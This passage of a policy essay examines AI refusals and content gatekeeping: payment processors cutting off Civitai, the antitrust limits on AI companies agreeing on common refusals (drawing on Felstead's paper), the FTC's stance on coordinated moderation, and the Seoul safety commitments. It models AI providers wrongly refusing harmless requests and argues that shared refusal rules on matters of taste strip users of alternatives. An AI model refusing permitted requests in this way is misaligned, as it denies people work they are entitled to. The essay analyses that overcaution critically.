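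These changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for the site's currency, which they spent on generating images. Civitai then banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site gave new laws in the United States and Europe as part of the reason, so the ban can't be attributed to the payment companies alone.

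Users had time to prepare, and they copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI tools, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Anyone who had saved a model could keep using it without paying anyone. The ban probably did more to stop casual users, who had to find the models again and might need to run them on their own computers.

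This kind of pressure also affects lawful material. Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic models, tools and posts, as well as depictions of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Erotica about imaginary adults harms no third party, but a payment company has little reason to distinguish it from fake nudes, because it earns only a small fee from either and both could involve it in a scandal.

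The customers who lose access have no contract with the processor, and often can't find out which company made the decision. A developer that Apple rejects can at least appeal to Apple. Governments can also privately pressure a gatekeeper into doing what they could not easily do by law. Apple's decision to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, took it away from iPhone users across the country. Apple insisted in September 2026 that it had acted for safety. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) was sceptical, commenting that Apple was never going to admit to bowing to government pressure.

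### Why rivals can't simply agree

AI providers could set a minimum themselves by agreeing to refuse the same things. A user refused by one company would then be refused by every other company that signed the agreement. This would help with the weakest-link problem, but competition law exists to stop companies from leaving customers without an alternative.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the US antitrust rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But agreements among rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually treated as illegal in themselves ("per se"), even if the rivals had good intentions.

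Felstead focuses mainly on agreements to pause the development of dangerous models, and discusses four versions proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| Version | How it works | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails tests for dangerous capabilities | High, because it may count as restricting output |
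| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor, and pauses if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | The law orders companies to pause | None |

The same reasoning probably applies to refusals. If Microsoft rules out erotica and OpenAI decides on its own to do the same, neither has broken the law, but if they promise each other not to offer it, a court could treat that as an agreement between rivals to withhold a product that customers want. Anthropic's published commitment to match careful competitors should be safe because no competitor has promised it anything in return.

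A provider is most tempted to break ranks when all its rivals refuse a request, so an agreement needs firm promises and a way to check that they are kept. But those features also make the agreement look more like a cartel.

### What Felstead concludes

Felstead thinks most cooperation on safety would survive an antitrust challenge. Companies that test one another's models or share incident reports are unlikely to face serious trouble. But legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even when a court would probably approve. This uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

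Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend a law that protects joint research so that it also covers pauses for safety, provided they are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific risk.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about frontier risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The agencies could issue new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for safety research.
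- Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to sue.

The old guidelines would have been little help as written. They presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, and ChatGPT alone had more than twice that share of chatbot users in May 2026.

The law on joint research already helps organisations that develop standards, because it requires courts to judge that work by the rule of reason. It does not protect joint ventures that restrict how their members market or supply products. Rivals would therefore face less legal risk if they wrote a common test for biological safeguards than if they promised one another not to sell any model that fails it.

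It is hard to tell how much fear of competition law holds companies back. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance, which suggests the concern is sincere. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 despite the uncertainty, and Felstead notes that no frontier company appears to have asked the Justice Department for its view. A company may also use competition law as an excuse when it doesn't want to share secrets with a rival.

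If an agreement among rivals does violate antitrust law, the companies that made it are liable. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. Private parties can normally recover three times their losses, and new guidelines would not stop them from suing.

### The FTC and coordinated moderation

The FTC has been suspicious of companies that act together on political speech. In February 2025 it opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship" and asked the public whether platforms' restrictions on users might result from anticompetitive conduct. That June it let two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that the combined company did not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers could still choose where to advertise.

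These steps suggest how the agency might react if the large AI companies agreed on which political opinions their models should decline to defend, although they concerned social media and advertising, and an inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law. The merger condition also follows the Sherman Act's distinction by letting a company make its own choice but not coordinate it with others.

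### Severe risks and matters of taste

An agreement among rivals on a shared minimum deserves legal protection when it covers weapons, but would be a bad idea for satire. The table uses the earlier example of ten providers, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly permitting a dangerous request and a 50 percent chance of wrongly refusing a harmless one. It compares the results when they decide independently and when they all adopt one common rule that is no more accurate than the average provider.

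| | Ten independent decisions | One common rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one provider permits the dangerous request | 65% | 10% |
| Every provider refuses the harmless request | 0.1% | 50% |

The common rule greatly reduces the danger in the first case and takes away the user's alternatives in the second. A rule against helping with biological weapons is clearly worth that loss. If the rule is narrow, it need not affect ordinary students much, since even the strictest models in Reflection AI's comparison answered nearly all the harmless biology prompts.

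A common rule on erotica, political opinions or rude limericks about a king removes most of the benefit of having several providers. If companies decided such matters jointly, the preferences of a few would have the force of law, with no vote or constitution to limit them. Even a sensible agreement on weapons could expand to cover these subjects if the companies got used to settling difficult questions together. An exemption from competition law should therefore name the risks it covers rather than protect anything companies call safety.

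At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies jointly committed to publish policies on how they would evaluate and reduce severe risks, and four more joined later. By March 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company writes its own policy, so the arrangement looks much less like a cartel but falls well short of a common minimum. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows weaker safeguards if a rival is careless. The commitments also don't bind companies that never signed or people who modify a model's weights after release.
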